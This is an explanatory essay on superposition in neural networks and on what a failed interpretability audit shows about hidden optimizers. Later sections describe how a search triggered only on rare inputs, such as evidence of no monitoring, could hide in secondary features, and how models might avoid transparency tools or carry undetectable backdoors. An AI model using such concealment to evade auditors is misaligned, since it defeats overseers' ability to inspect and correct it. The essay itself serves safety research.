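So far, the individual hidden units have had no special status. Rotating all the feature directions together leaves every dot product, and therefore every output, unchanged. Asking what a single unit stands for is pointless, since the answer changes with the rotation. But a real neuron has its own activation function, which acts only on that neuron's summed input, so rotating the directions would change what the network does.

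Elhage and colleagues therefore added a ReLU to the hidden layer:

h = ReLU(Wx)

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

The researchers gave this network ten features and five neurons, and made each feature 0.75 times as important as the one before it. For each level of sparsity they displayed, they trained 1,000 copies and kept the one with the lowest loss. When each feature was present in at least half of the inputs, each neuron responded to one feature, and the five least important features had no neuron. When each feature was present in about 20% to 50% of inputs, the three most important features kept their own neurons. The other two neurons stored three features in a kind of binary code, where one feature activated only the first neuron, another activated only the second, and the third activated both.

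As *p* fell further, more neurons became polysemantic. Below about 0.04, each feature corresponded to a pair of neurons. Five neurons form exactly ten pairs, so all ten features fit, and each neuron belonged to four pairs. Someone who examined a single neuron would find four unrelated meanings, although the network as a whole kept the ten features distinct.

A weakness of this version is that copying an input doesn't require an activation function in the hidden layer. When the researchers gave the hidden neurons biases, training pushed their totals above zero, where a ReLU has no effect. The binary code may therefore result partly from the lack of biases in the hidden layer.

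### Capacity as a budget

Two follow-ups appeared before the end of 2022. In October, Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues, most of them from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, asked how a network should divide its dimensions among features. In *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022), they defined a feature's capacity by a formula equivalent to dimensionality. Each feature's capacity lies between 0 and 1, and the capacities cannot add up to more than the number of dimensions, so they treated capacity as a limited resource.

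The network has a limited amount of capacity to divide among features. If a little more capacity would reduce the loss more for feature A than for feature B, moving some from B to A improves the network. This continues until extra capacity would help both equally, A has a whole dimension, or B has no capacity left. Features share dimensions only when these benefits become equal at capacities between 0 and 1, which explains why so many features in the toy model had a capacity of exactly 0 or 1.

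To get exact answers, Scherlis and colleagues studied a network with a different task. It had to output a single number, the sum of the squares of all the features weighted by their importance, and it had fewer squaring neurons than features. In this model, whether features should share dimensions depends on their kurtosis, which measures how much of a variable's spread comes from rare, large values. A bell curve has a kurtosis of 3. At or below 3, the network should give whole dimensions to the most important features and ignore the rest. Above 3, features of middling importance should share dimensions.

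Rare features have high kurtosis. If a feature is spread evenly around zero when it is present, its kurtosis is 9/(5*p*), which exceeds 3 when *p* is below 0.6. At *p* = 0.05 the kurtosis is 36, and among the features that share dimensions, the most important can be about 17 times as important as the least.

The toy model of Elhage and colleagues arranged its shared features in many small, separate shapes, whereas the squaring network put all of its shared features into one large group. Scherlis and colleagues showed that any network that uses its whole budget must consist of such groups, at right angles to one another, with sizes that depend on the network's design. Small groups make neurons easier to interpret because one can choose axes so that each neuron mixes only a few features, while in a large group every neuron mixes many.

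### Same loss, different neurons

In the second follow-up, *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022) tested whether polysemantic neurons are avoidable. Their network's inputs were already in superposition, because a fixed table of random weights mixed 512 features into 64 numbers. On average, eight features were present in each input. The network had to recover all 512 features using a hidden layer of 1,024 neurons, enough for each feature to have its own. They called a neuron monosemantic if a single feature accounted for more than 99.9% of its total response when they presented the features one at a time.

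They trained several networks that differed only in learning rate, the setting that controls how far each step of gradient descent moves the weights. All reached the same loss, but their neurons were very different. At the highest rate, 503 of the 512 features had exactly one monosemantic neuron, and five had two. At low rates, many neurons fired for most of the features.

The monosemantic neurons had moderately negative biases, so weak signals, which probably came from interference, did not activate them. Jermyn and colleagues therefore started training with the biases near −1 and let them drift slowly upwards. This produced mostly monosemantic networks at every learning rate they tried. Each network still had 65 neurons that responded to many features, but these made only a small, simple correction to the outputs.

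The method reduced performance little or not at all. With 16 to 128 neurons, the loss was indistinguishable from that of networks trained in the usual way. With 256 to 512 it was slightly higher, and with more neurons than features it was lower. Wider layers also had more monosemantic neurons, but they needed more computation, and when the researchers tried to reduce the computation by removing connections, the loss rose considerably. The researchers never worked out what the most polysemantic networks were computing, although they had generated the data and knew every feature in it. Measured by loss, those networks performed as well as the ones the researchers could explain.

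Polysemantic neurons can also appear in a network that has enough room for all its features. Scherlis and colleagues note that features at right angles to each other produce polysemantic neurons if their directions are rotated away from the neurons' axes. Random starting weights can also produce them. Shi and colleagues describe work from 2024 in which two features began training on the same neuron by chance and stayed there, even though each could have had its own.

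### What carries over to real networks

Kshitij Sachan at Redwood, McGrath at DeepMind, and Jeffrey Wu and Dan Mossing at OpenAI soon reproduced several of the experiments independently, confirming the basic results. Their work makes a programming error unlikely, but it covers only the same toy networks.

Elhage and colleagues showed that superposition can be the "ground truth" of a trained network, rather than just a convenient way of describing one. They hypothesized that real networks are noisy simulations of much larger ones in which every feature has its own neuron, but wrote of their findings that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks." They expected superposition itself to carry over, along with the mixture of monosemantic and polysemantic neurons. They were much less sure about the geometry, which seemed to them almost "too elegant to be true", and about the sudden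 jumps between shapes they saw during training.

This caution is justified. The toy features are mostly independent and equally rare, whereas real features come in related groups, such as fur and whiskers, and vary widely in frequency. How much features share dimensions also depends on how rare and how important they are, and nobody had measured either in a language model. If real features were common enough, the same theory would predict little or no superposition.

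Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) later extended the approach from features to the weights between them. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, they used toy models to study weights that exist only because of interference. They had come to see these weights as a central problem for anyone who wants to describe a model's circuits in general, not just explain its behaviour on one example.

The toy network's task also differs from a language model's. Its hidden layer only has to store features so that the output can reproduce them, whereas a language model uses its features to calculate new ones. Elhage and colleagues tested this kind of calculation separately by training a network to output the absolute value of each feature.

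## Whether a network can also compute in superposition

A search is a computation, so the storage results alone don't show whether a search could run unnoticed in a packed layer. Its steps would have to share neurons with other computations and still give roughly correct outputs.

### The absolute-value experiment

Elhage and colleagues chose the absolute value as their test because ReLU neurons can compute it in a simple way:

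|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

For x = −0.6, the first term is 0 and the second is 0.6. One neuron handles positive values and another handles negative values, and neither is enough alone. The network therefore has to use the ReLU in its hidden layer, which the earlier copying task did not require.

Each feature is present with probability *p*, now with a random value between −1 and 1. The network computes

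h = ReLU(W₁x)

y′ = ReLU(W₂h + b)

and learns the two tables of weights separately. With three features and six neurons, training produced the obvious solution of two neurons per feature.

In the main experiment, a network with only 40 neurons had to compute the absolute values of 100 features, each 0.8 times as important as the one before it. Without superposition, 40 neurons can handle 20 features, and the other 80 make up only about 1.2% of the total importance. When features were common, each neuron was used for a single feature. When they were rare enough, each neuron was used for several, and the network computed approximate absolute values for more features than it had neurons. We can't tell from the loss how much the network gained from this, because making features rarer also changes the task.

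At intermediate levels of sparsity, the neurons for the most important features tended to respond to one feature each, while some others became highly polysemantic. Many neurons had one large weight, for a primary feature, and smaller weights for secondary features. Suppose a neuron has a weight of 1 for feature A and 0.2 for each of B, C and D, and that the four are equally rare and never appear together. B, C and D can't produce an activation above 0.2, so every stronger activation comes from A. Activations caused by A fall below 0.2 only a fifth of the time, while those caused by the other three always do, so only about one weak activation in 16 comes from A.

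Elhage and colleagues had seen the same pattern in real language models. The raters in the SoLU experiment would have passed this neuron and labelled it "A".

### One feature protected at another's expense

Elhage and colleagues also worked out how one of these networks fits in extra features. Most of its weights computed absolute values in the ordinary way, but in two places a pair of neurons used a more elaborate method.

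In each pair, one neuron serves two features, A and B, with unequal weights. It reads A with a weight of 2 and B with a weight of −1/2, and it passes its activation to A's output with a weight of 1/2 and to B's with a weight of 2. If A is 0.8 and B is absent, the activation is 1.6. A's output receives the correct 0.8, but B's output receives 3.2 instead of 0. If B is −0.8 and A is absent, the activation is 0.4. B's output receives the correct 0.8, and A's output receives 0.2 instead of 0. With equal weights, each feature would disturb the other's output by 0.8, so the unequal weights quadruple A's effect on B's output and reduce B's effect on A's output to a quarter.

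A false reading of 3.2 would produce a large loss, since its square is more than 10. The other neuron in the pair prevents this by strongly suppressing B's output whenever A would disturb it. Suppose this neuron's activation equals A when A is positive, and it connects to B's output with a weight of −5. When A is 0.8, B's output receives 3.2 − 4 = −0.8, which the final ReLU turns into 0.

The network makes errors when both features are present. With A at 0.8 and B at −0.8, the shared neuron's activation is 2, so B's output receives 4 − 4 = 0 when it should receive 0.8. A's output is 1.0, which is slightly too high. Losing B adds a squared error of at most 1, and only when the two rare features coincide.

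### How many computations fit

In the absolute-value network, only the hidden layer uses superposition. Each input and output has its own dimension. In a language model, a layer that computes in superposition would probably also receive its input features and pass on its results in superposition.

*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) studies this harder case with features that are either 0 or 1. The network has to compute the AND of every pair of features, which is 1 if both are present and 0 otherwise. The obvious method gives each pair its own neuron, which computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1). For 1,000 features, this takes 499,500 neurons.

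Their alternative connects each neuron to a random subset of the features, so that it fires when at least two of them are present. A later layer computes whether features A and B are both present by averaging the neurons that read both. Suppose there are 10,000 neurons and each reads a random tenth of the 1,000 features. About 100 neurons then read both A and B, and about 10 of those also read any given third feature, C. If A and B are present, all 100 neurons output 1 and the average is 1. If A and C are present instead, only the 10 neurons that read all three features fire, and the average is 0.1. The correct answer is 0, but 0.1 is close enough to tell the two cases apart. Because each neuron reads about 100 features, it helps to compute thousands of ANDs.

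When the input features are in superposition, the number of neurons needed grows roughly as the two-thirds power of the number of features, ignoring logarithmic factors. Eight times as many features need about four times as many neurons. Hänni and colleagues also designed layers that clean up errors between steps. With these, a network of width *d* can imitate a circuit of width about *d*^1.5 through many layers, provided that only a few features are active at each step.

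They also proved that a wide layer with random weights already contains all these ANDs, in that a suitable average can recover them. This complicates using probes to look for an optimizer, because a probe might detect "the user asked for a plan AND the plan involves money" in a layer that makes no use of that combination.

Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, found the first upper limit on this kind of packing. They count the tasks a network might have to perform. There are 1,000! ways to reorder 1,000 features, and specifying one takes about 8,530 bits. A network design that can perform any of these reorderings, depending on its weights, therefore needs at least that many bits of weights. At eight bits per weight, that is 1,067 weights, slightly fewer than the 1,089 in a 33-by-33 matrix connecting 33 neurons. The same reasoning applies to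 computing a chosen list of ANDs. In general, *n* neurons have about *n*² weights between them and can compute at most on the order of *n*²/log *n* features. Adler and Shavit also give a construction that comes close to this limit, and they report that later experiments found one of its techniques in small networks trained in the usual way.

The half a million ANDs in the example don't break the limit, because that task includes every pair and the weights don't have to record which pairs to compute. The figure of 10,000 neurons also leaves out the weights that read off each answer.

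If only a fixed number of features are ever present at once, doubling a layer's width roughly squares the number of features it can store but only about quadruples the number it can compute. A layer might therefore store far more features than it could calculate with.

These results show what well-chosen weights could do. Hänni and colleagues acknowledged that real models may differ. They wrote that it was still open whether a significant fraction of real features are sparse, and that their entire approach to the problem could turn out to be "thoroughly confused".

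### A disputed example

A trained network that computed more functions than it had neurons would be better evidence, and a new example seemed to appear in 2025. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun and colleagues (2025) trained a network with 50 neurons to compute the ReLU of each of 100 features. The network had a lower loss than the naive solution, which gives one neuron to each of 50 features and ignores the other 50. Braun and colleagues called this compressed computation. They already suspected that it might differ from computation in superposition, because the solution seemed to depend less on sparsity than the theory predicts.

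Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced the gain to a side effect of the design. The network had a residual stream, a running list of numbers that each layer of a transformer reads from and adds its output to. The 100 features entered this stream along fixed random directions that were not exactly at right angles, so a little of each feature leaked into the outputs for the others. This effectively changed the task from ReLU(x) to ReLU(x) + Mx, where M is a table of small unintended mixing weights. The network's advantage grew with the size of M and vanished when the researchers removed M. The neurons were mostly dealing with the mixing, and the network was not computing 100 separate functions.

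*Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026) describes a version without the residual connection, and so without the mixing. The network again learned the naive solution when training penalised the square of each error, but it probably did compute in superposition when training penalised the fourth power.

Packing replaces a few large errors with many small ones, so whether it helps may depend on how errors are penalised. Suppose a network can either miss one value of 0.8 completely or get eight outputs wrong by 0.3 each. The total squared errors are 0.64 and 0.72, so missing one value is slightly better. With fourth powers, the totals are about 0.41 and 0.06, which strongly favours the eight small errors. Language models train on a different penalty, −ln *p*, and the toy results don't show whether it favours packing.

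### Noise that builds up

Another limitation of the absolute-value network is that it packs only one layer, and the worst errors appear from the second layer onwards. Linsefors and Bushnaq (2025) considered this limitation decisive in *Circuits in Superposition 2*.

In one thought experiment, many small circuits share one large network, and only a few are active on any input. An active circuit shares some neurons with inactive ones, so a little of its signal leaks into them. In the next layer, the inactive circuits' weights process the leaked signal like any other input and send the result into neurons that the active circuit is using. One inactive circuit adds little noise, but the noise from hundreds of them adds up. The active circuits carry this noise forward, and every layer adds more.

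If the network is *D* neurons wide, each circuit needs *d* neurons per layer, and *z* circuits are active at once, the number of circuits that fit is at most about

*D*²/(*z*²*d*²)

apart from logarithmic factors. Like Adler and Shavit's limit, this grows with the square of the width. Even reaching it requires a way to suppress noise, such as neurons that stay at zero unless their input is large enough.

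*Rotations in Superposition* tested the theory on a network whose weights were set by hand. Each circuit in the network rotated an arrow by a fixed angle at every layer, but only if a switch inside the circuit was on. Each circuit needed four neurons, so a layer of 1,000 neurons could hold only 250 circuits without sharing neurons, but the network fitted in 557. With one circuit active, all 557 did better than guessing for the first two rotations, and the average circuit did so for four of the five. With three active, at least one circuit failed on the first rotation. Once the noise was large enough to turn on neurons that should have been off, those neurons let through more noise, which turned on still more neurons.

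One of the researchers wrote in reply to a reader that the theory works when *T*(*d*/*D*)² is below 0.004, where *T* is the number of circuits. For layers of 1,000 neurons and circuits of this size, that means fewer than 250 circuits, which leaves no room for packing. If the same threshold holds in wider networks, a layer of 10,000 neurons could hold 25,000 such circuits, ten times as many as would fit without sharing. The test is therefore better evidence about small networks than about large ones. It also used a general-purpose design set by hand, and the researchers knew of better ways to do this task.

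Linsefors drew a stronger conclusion in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* (November 2026). She expects a typical transformer trained close to its full capacity to have something like superposition in the residual stream, but not in its neurons. She argues that superposition everywhere would create too much noise, that the residual stream needs compression much more than the neurons do, and that correcting the errors is probably not worthwhile. She also cites a measurement in which VPD, a method for splitting a model's weights into components, found fewer active components in the MLP layers than there are neurons.

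The noise argument is persuasive for deep circuits that work independently of one another. It is weaker for shallow circuits, where errors have fewer layers to accumulate, and for very wide models. Bushnaq guessed that wider models have more circuits per neuron, but doubted that any real model comes close to the theoretical limit. Direct measurements will matter more than these guesses. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases sampled.

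*Rotations in Superposition* tentatively suggests that many facts may share one circuit, which would help explain how models remember so many facts if their neurons are not packed. For example, "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The capital of France is" both lead to "Paris", so a model can use the same neurons for both without having to keep two computations apart.

### Which searches packing could hide

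None of these works discusses hidden optimizers, so applying them to a search is an extrapolation. But in both the toy models and the theory, the easiest computations to pack into superposition are those that are needed for few inputs and matter little to the loss.

A search that runs on every input is a poor candidate for computation in superposition, because it never leaves its neurons free for another computation. The two-feature storage model illustrates the problem. Suppose a feature that appears in 1% of inputs has to share its dimension with another feature. If the other appears in 5% of inputs, storing the two as opposites gives a loss of about 0.0002, compared with 0.0033 for ignoring the rarer one. If the other is always present, sharing also gives a loss of 0.0033, so the network gains nothing by it.

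A search that ran all the time would also leave room for fewer other circuits. In Linsefors and Bushnaq's formula, the number of circuits that fit falls with the square of the number active at once. If the search kept ten small circuits running all the time, the limit would be at most a hundredth of what it is with one active circuit. Training would favour giving the search its own neurons if it improved predictions a great deal, as happened with the most important features in the absolute-value network, but would put little pressure on the network to develop a search that improved them very little.

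Depth also makes a search harder to pack into superposition. A search that generates options, scores them and compares the scores needs several steps in sequence, and noise accumulates at each one. Error correction could keep a packed search working, as Hänni and colleagues showed in theory, but it would take up neurons that the network could use for something else.

A constant search could still be hard to find. Its machinery would always be active, but each option it considered could be rare, and the network could represent those options in superposition. On Linsefors's view, the search's intermediate results could also be in superposition while they travel through the residual stream. Even without superposition, a search can be hard to recognise, for example if its features don't line up with individual neurons or if it uses circuits that also do ordinary work.

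A search that runs only on rare inputs is a better candidate for superposition. Suppose a model plans ahead only when the text contains a chess problem, or only when it finds evidence that nobody is monitoring it. The search would be inactive on almost all training text, so its neurons would be free for other uses and its errors would hardly affect the average loss. It could be stored as a set of secondary features, with small weights on neurons that respond most strongly to something else. An auditor who labelled those neurons by their strongest activations would see only ordinary topics and could miss the search.

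The most visible part of such a search might be the switch that turns it on. The switch has to check every input and resist noise, or the search would start at the wrong times. In the rotation circuits, the switch took up two of the four neurons. But a switch can look harmless by itself, since any model trained on text about chess might have a neuron that fires on chess notation.

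## From "not found" to "not present": what the inference needs

An auditor who labels each neuron by the inputs that activate it most could overlook a search that runs only on rare inputs. The auditor's report that there was no optimizer would still be some evidence, but its strength depends on what the auditor could have found. If the auditor had examined and understood everything in the model, the report would establish that no optimizer was present. Otherwise, we need to know how likely the audit was to find an optimizer if there was one.

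### Going through every feature

Elhage and colleagues explained in the toy-model paper why superposition matters for safety. They wanted to be confident that a model would never do certain things, such as deliberately deceive people, but it was unclear how anyone could show this. The most promising tool they could see was a list of every feature in the model, which would give researchers a "universal quantifier", the logical term for "for every". A few good experiments can support a claim about one part of a network, such as "this neuron detects curves", but a single unexamined part could make it false that no part of the network runs a search.

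Hubinger had drawn a similar distinction earlier in 2022, in the forum post *A transparency and interpretability tech tree*. He used "best-case transparency" for picking a piece of a model and understanding it, and "worst-case transparency" for being able to answer the question "does X exist in the model anywhere?" He wrote that most work on transparency tools had gone into the best case.

In a network where every feature has its own neuron, an auditor can list the features by going through the neurons. If the features are at right angles but don't line up with neurons, the auditor can find one direction, remove it from the activations, and look for the next in what remains. Neither method works reliably under superposition. Suppose a network stores three features in two dimensions, with their directions 120 degrees apart. The auditor identifies the first feature and deletes the part of every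 activation that lies along it. The other two directions each lose a quarter of their squared length, and what remains of them points in opposite directions along a single line. The auditor could easily mistake them for one feature with a positive and a negative end. Removing that line leaves nothing, so the auditor counts two features instead of three.

An auditor who already knew the three directions would not have this problem. Given a full list of feature directions, compressed sensing can usually recover how active each feature is, which in effect turns the layer into a larger one with a neuron for each feature. Elhage and colleagues therefore called any method that produces such a list a "solution to superposition". They thought finding one was achievable for toy models but looked very difficult for modern language models.

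A full list of features would not be enough by itself. Elhage and colleagues pointed out in a footnote that a model that represents the world has to represent bad behaviour too. A model needs some notion of deception to summarise *Othello* or to warn a user about a fraudulent email, so finding a deception feature proves little. A useful safety claim would be that no deception feature takes part in certain circuits, such as those that determine what the model tells its user, rather than that the model has no such feature. Anthropic's *Scaling Monosemanticity* later reported features for deception and power-seeking in a full-size language model, Claude 3 Sonnet. It said that the mere existence of these features should not change anyone's view of how dangerous models are, and that a satisfactory analysis would probably involve the circuits they belong to.

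The same applies to search, since a model that can discuss chess strategy presumably has features for plans, goals and candidate moves whether or not it plans anything itself. Hubinger made the related point that even if each part of a model is readable on its own, deception could still come from how the parts interact.

Elhage and colleagues also considered and rejected the shortcut of studying a model only on a narrow range of inputs. Their toy networks tended to place features that appear together at right angles to each other, so anyone who looked only at inputs containing one such group would have seen hardly any superposition. If real models behave the same way, an auditor might read a model quite cleanly on a narrow range of text, such as recipes. But that wouldn't be enough to support a safety claim, which has to hold for everything the model might read, including text unlike any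 in its training data.

The enumeration argument is still an aspiration. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) lists as open questions whether anyone can definitively prove that a dangerous mechanism is absent, and whether "enumerative safety" can reliably identify all the relevant mechanisms. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (2026) warns that the feature lists researchers can now extract may leave out important features that are entangled with others, and may not match the model's computations.

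### What a failed search is worth

An incomplete search can still provide evidence that a model has no hidden optimizer. Suppose 200 of 1,000 language models contain one, and a method detects half of those with no false positives. It finds nothing in 900 models, 100 of which still contain an optimizer. A negative result therefore lowers the probability that a model contains one from 20% to about 11%.

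In general, let *p* be the probability that the model contains an optimizer, as judged before the search, and let *d* be the detection probability, the chance that the search would find an optimizer if there were one. After a search that finds nothing, Bayes' rule gives

posterior = *p*(1 − *d*) / (*p*(1 − *d*) + 1 − *p*)

The numerator is the probability that an optimizer is present and the search misses it. The denominator adds the probability that there is no optimizer to find. With *p* = 0.2, the results are:

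| Detection probability *d* | Probability of an optimizer after finding nothing |
|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.197 |
| 0.5 | 0.111 |
| 0.9 | 0.024 |
| 0.99 | 0.0025 |

The search in the first row has hardly any bearing on the question, while the one in the last row nearly settles it. Lowering the probability from 0.2 to 0.01 requires a *d* of about 0.96, and lowering it to 0.001 requires 0.996.

Unless *p* is already 0 or 1, a failed search that could have succeeded is always some evidence of absence, because any *d* above zero makes the posterior lower than *p*. The saying that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence is therefore wrong if taken literally. It is still a reasonable warning about searches like the one in the first row, which lowers the probability only from 0.2 to 0.197.

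The starting value of 0.2 is only an illustration, and nobody has a good way to measure the real one. It matters because a failed search multiplies the odds of an optimizer by 1 − *d*, whatever those odds were. If *d* is 0.5, two people could agree on every detail of the search and still disagree about the model, because one who began with a probability of 0.02 would end at about 0.01, and one who began at 0.8 would end at about 0.67.

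### A wreck in an area already searched

Search planners use the same rule to look for lost ships and aircraft. After Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009, searchers on two ships spent 31 days listening for the underwater beacons on its two flight recorders and heard nothing. Sonar searches in 2009 and 2010 also failed.

French investigators then asked a group of analysts to work out where the wreck was likely to be, given the searches that had failed. In *Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447*, the analysts (Stone, Keller and colleagues, 2014) estimated that a ship passing within 1,730 metres of a working beacon had a 0.9 chance of detecting it, and that a beacon had a 0.8 chance of surviving the crash. If the two beacons survived or failed independently, the chance of detecting at least one was 0.92. If they always survived or failed together, it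 was 0.72. The analysts thought this more likely and settled on 0.77.

So when the ships heard no signal, the probability that the wreck lay in the area they had covered fell, but not to zero. The analysts doubted the beacons, so they also drew a second map assuming that neither had worked. In 2011, a new search began near the centre of the probability map and found the wreck within a week, in an area that the listening ships had covered thoroughly. Investigators recovered one of the recorders with its beacon still attached, and the beacon gave no signal when they connected it to a fully charged battery. A comment on the paper, *Discussion of "Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447"* (2014), points out that the searchers would never have found the wreck if they had treated the area as cleared.

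An audit of a neural network can fail in the same way if the auditor looks in the right place for a signal that isn't there. Repeating the audit doesn't help. For the first six days after the crash, aircraft and ships searched for floating debris and found none, and Stone and colleagues gave a 70% chance that this search had been ineffective for some unknown reason. An auditor with the same doubt about an interpretability method can never claim a *d* above 0.3 for it, however many times it is run. If the probability of an optimizer starts at 0.2, these repeated runs can't lower it below about 0.149. Ten independent searches, each with a 0.3 chance of success, would lower it to 0.007 if they all found nothing.

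Searching for a hidden optimizer differs from searching for the aircraft in one important way: the optimizer may not exist. The aircraft had to be somewhere, so a failed search in one area made every other area more likely. A failed search for an optimizer mostly raises the probability that there is none, and slightly raises the probability that one is in the unread part of the model. Suppose there is a 0.2 probability that a model contains an optimizer, which would sit in a single place and be equally likely to be anywhere in the model. If an auditor reads 30% of the model perfectly and finds nothing, the probability that the model contains an optimizer falls from 0.2 to 0.149, but the probability that there is one in the other 70% rises from 0.14 to 0.149.

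### Examined, active and recognised

To find an optimizer, an auditor has to examine the relevant part of the model, use an input that makes the optimizer run, and recognise what it is doing. The detection probability, *d*, is the product of the probabilities of these three steps, each conditional on the earlier ones succeeding. If each is one half, *d* is 0.125, and a failed search lowers the probability of an optimizer from 0.2 to about 0.18. An auditor who examines a tenth of the model, activates the optimizer half the time and would recognise it 40% of the time has a *d* of 0.02, as in the first row of the table. Because *d* can't be larger than the smallest of the three probabilities, reading more of the model helps little if the auditor wouldn't recognise an optimizer.

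Activity matters because most methods record what a network does on particular inputs. If one input in a million sets the optimizer off, an auditor who tries 100,000 random inputs has about a 10% chance of including such an input, and needs three million for a 95% chance. The odds are worse if the model is trying to avoid detection. Hubinger worried that a model that knows about transparency tools could adopt a simple policy of not thinking about deception very often, or could misbehave only in situations that researchers find very hard to simulate. An auditor who reads the weights directly doesn't need the right input, but can still miss hidden behaviour. Goldwasser and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a malicious developer can plant hidden behaviour in some kinds of classifier that nobody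 can feasibly detect, even with full access to the weights and training data.

Recognition is the hardest of the three to estimate, because it depends on what a learned search looks like. A textbook search generates candidates, scores them and uses the scores to refine its choice. NicholasKees and janus argued in *Searching for Search* that people rarely search this way, and that a trained network may not either. They measured a search by how far it narrows the options. Picking one out of 2^N possibilities takes *N* bits of optimization, so choosing one of 1,024 travel plans takes ten bits. A traveller who first notices that every workable plan includes a morning flight might cut the 1,024 plans to 16 without considering them one by one. That step accounts for six of the ten bits, but an auditor looking for a long list of candidate plans would not find one.

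Compressing a problem can shrink it, as can searching over constraints like the morning flight. Strong chess players remember positions from real games much better than beginners do because they store familiar groups of pieces as single units, and this advantage disappears when the pieces are placed at random. NicholasKees and janus expected that the more compressed a network's candidates are, the harder they would be to detect, because compression removes the regularities that distinguish a signal from noise.

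A probe's failure to find candidates is evidence only against candidates in a format the probe can read. Positive results are also unreliable. A probe trained to find "king safety" in a chess network might be responding to the number of pieces on the board, which is strongly correlated with king safety.

NicholasKees and janus suggested looking for search machinery that is separate from whatever specifies the goal. They thought the two might be separate because solving a large problem means solving smaller ones along the way, so a general-purpose search has to accept different targets. They admitted they didn't know what form a target would take inside a network.

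One well-studied learned planner is in a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes around a grid onto targets. The network learned by trial and error, without a built-in planning algorithm. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) worked out much of how it plans. Its hidden state has 96 channels, each a grid with one number for each square of the puzzle. In some channels, a high number on a square means that a box there will later move in a particular direction, such as right. The network starts partial paths at the boxes and at the targets and extends them square by square. Walls and other obstacles produce negative numbers, which spread back along a path and erase its last few steps so that an alternative can take over. If two good paths remain, the stronger one suppresses the other.

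This is recognisably planning, but the network doesn't list complete plans or score them in a separate step. Training penalised it for every move, yet the path channels contain no measure of a path's length. The network tends to choose shorter paths because they are the first to connect a box to a target. An auditor who searched these channels for a calculation of path length might have concluded that the network wasn't optimizing anything.

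Taufeeque and colleagues call the network a mesa-optimizer and consider it proof that agentic mesa-optimizers exist. They had advantages that an auditor of a language model would lack. Earlier researchers had shown that the network played better with extra computation time and had located its plans with probes, so the team knew there was a planner to find. The network also laid out its plans on a map of the puzzle. The team found the planner even though they could not label 21 of the 96 channels, so finding a planner does not require understanding the whole network.

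### Why coverage is not detection

Coverage, the share of a model that researchers have explained, can be a very poor estimate of *d*. Suppose researchers have explained 30% of a model, and an optimizer in it consists of ten parts scattered at random. If any one part is enough to reveal the optimizer, the researchers miss it only when all ten parts fall in the unexplained 70%. This happens with probability 0.7¹⁰, or about 0.03, so *d* is about 0.97. If the parts look harmless separately and the researchers need all ten to see what they do, the same 30% coverage gives a *d* of 0.3¹⁰, or about 0.000006.

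| Parts needed to recognise the optimizer | *d* at 30% coverage | Probability after finding nothing, from 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Any 1 of 10 | 0.97 | 0.007 |
| Any 3 of 10 | 0.62 | 0.087 |
| Any 5 of 10 | 0.15 | 0.175 |
| All 10 | 0.000006 | 0.200 |

People who disagree about how much weight to give a 30% reading may therefore be disagreeing about which row applies. The first row would suit an optimizer with one unmistakable component, such as an explicit representation of a goal whose pursuit has no innocent explanation. Lower rows would suit an optimizer made from the same components as ordinary computation. For example, a comparison of two chess moves might look much like any other comparison.

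The assumption that the parts are scattered at random overstates the auditor's chances in one respect, because researchers tend to explain the features that are common, strong and easy to name. If they have explained 30% of a model's features overall but only 3% of the rare ones, and the optimizer consists of rare ones, then even in the most favourable row *d* falls from 0.97 to about 0.26. The assumption also understates the auditor's chances in another respect, because the parts of an optimizer have to be connected, so an auditor who notices something odd about one can follow the weights to the others.

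An experiment on rhyme shows that following connections is both difficult and useful. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) asked language models to complete couplets. Given "She felt a sudden sense of fright," a model might continue "and hoped that dawn would end the night." To find where the model stores the rhyme, they also ran it on a version of the line ending in "fear" and copied some of the resulting activations into the run on the original line. If the model then produced a line that rhymed with "fear", the copied activations must have carried the rhyme.

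In Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, copying everything at the line break in the most effective layer switched the rhyme 63% of the time. To find which attention heads, the separate components of an attention layer, were responsible, Ma and Rui copied one head at a time. No single head in the relevant layers had a measurable effect. They then ranked the heads by how strongly each linked the line break to the rhyming word and copied the highest-ranked ones together. Copying the top three had almost no effect, but copying the top five switched the rhyme 46% of the time.

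Testing every head separately would have covered all of them and detected nothing. Testing every combination is impractical because 600 heads can form about 640 billion groups of five. Ma and Rui succeeded because they used the strength of the links to choose which heads to test together. Their percentages are rough because they come from only five pairs of prompts, and a mechanism that carries a rhyme forward is very different from a hidden optimizer. But this is a real case in which testing the parts one at a time would have missed the mechanism.

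The same experiment shows how false alarms arise. Ma and Rui trained linear probes to predict the coming rhyme from the activations at the line break. The probes worked in the largest models of all three families tested, but copying those activations had a substantial effect only in Gemma-3-27B. The other models relied on the rhyming word and made almost no use of the information at the line break. A researcher using only the probes would therefore have concluded that these models used a plan at the line break when they did not.

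If a method raises false alarms at a rate *f*, the term 1 − *p* in the formula becomes (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*), and finding nothing is weaker evidence that no optimizer is present. With *p* = 0.2, *d* = 0.5 and *f* = 0.3, finding nothing leaves a probability of 0.15 that there is an optimizer, instead of 0.11. If *f* equals *d*, the method reports an optimizer equally often in models with and without one, so finding nothing provides no evidence either way.

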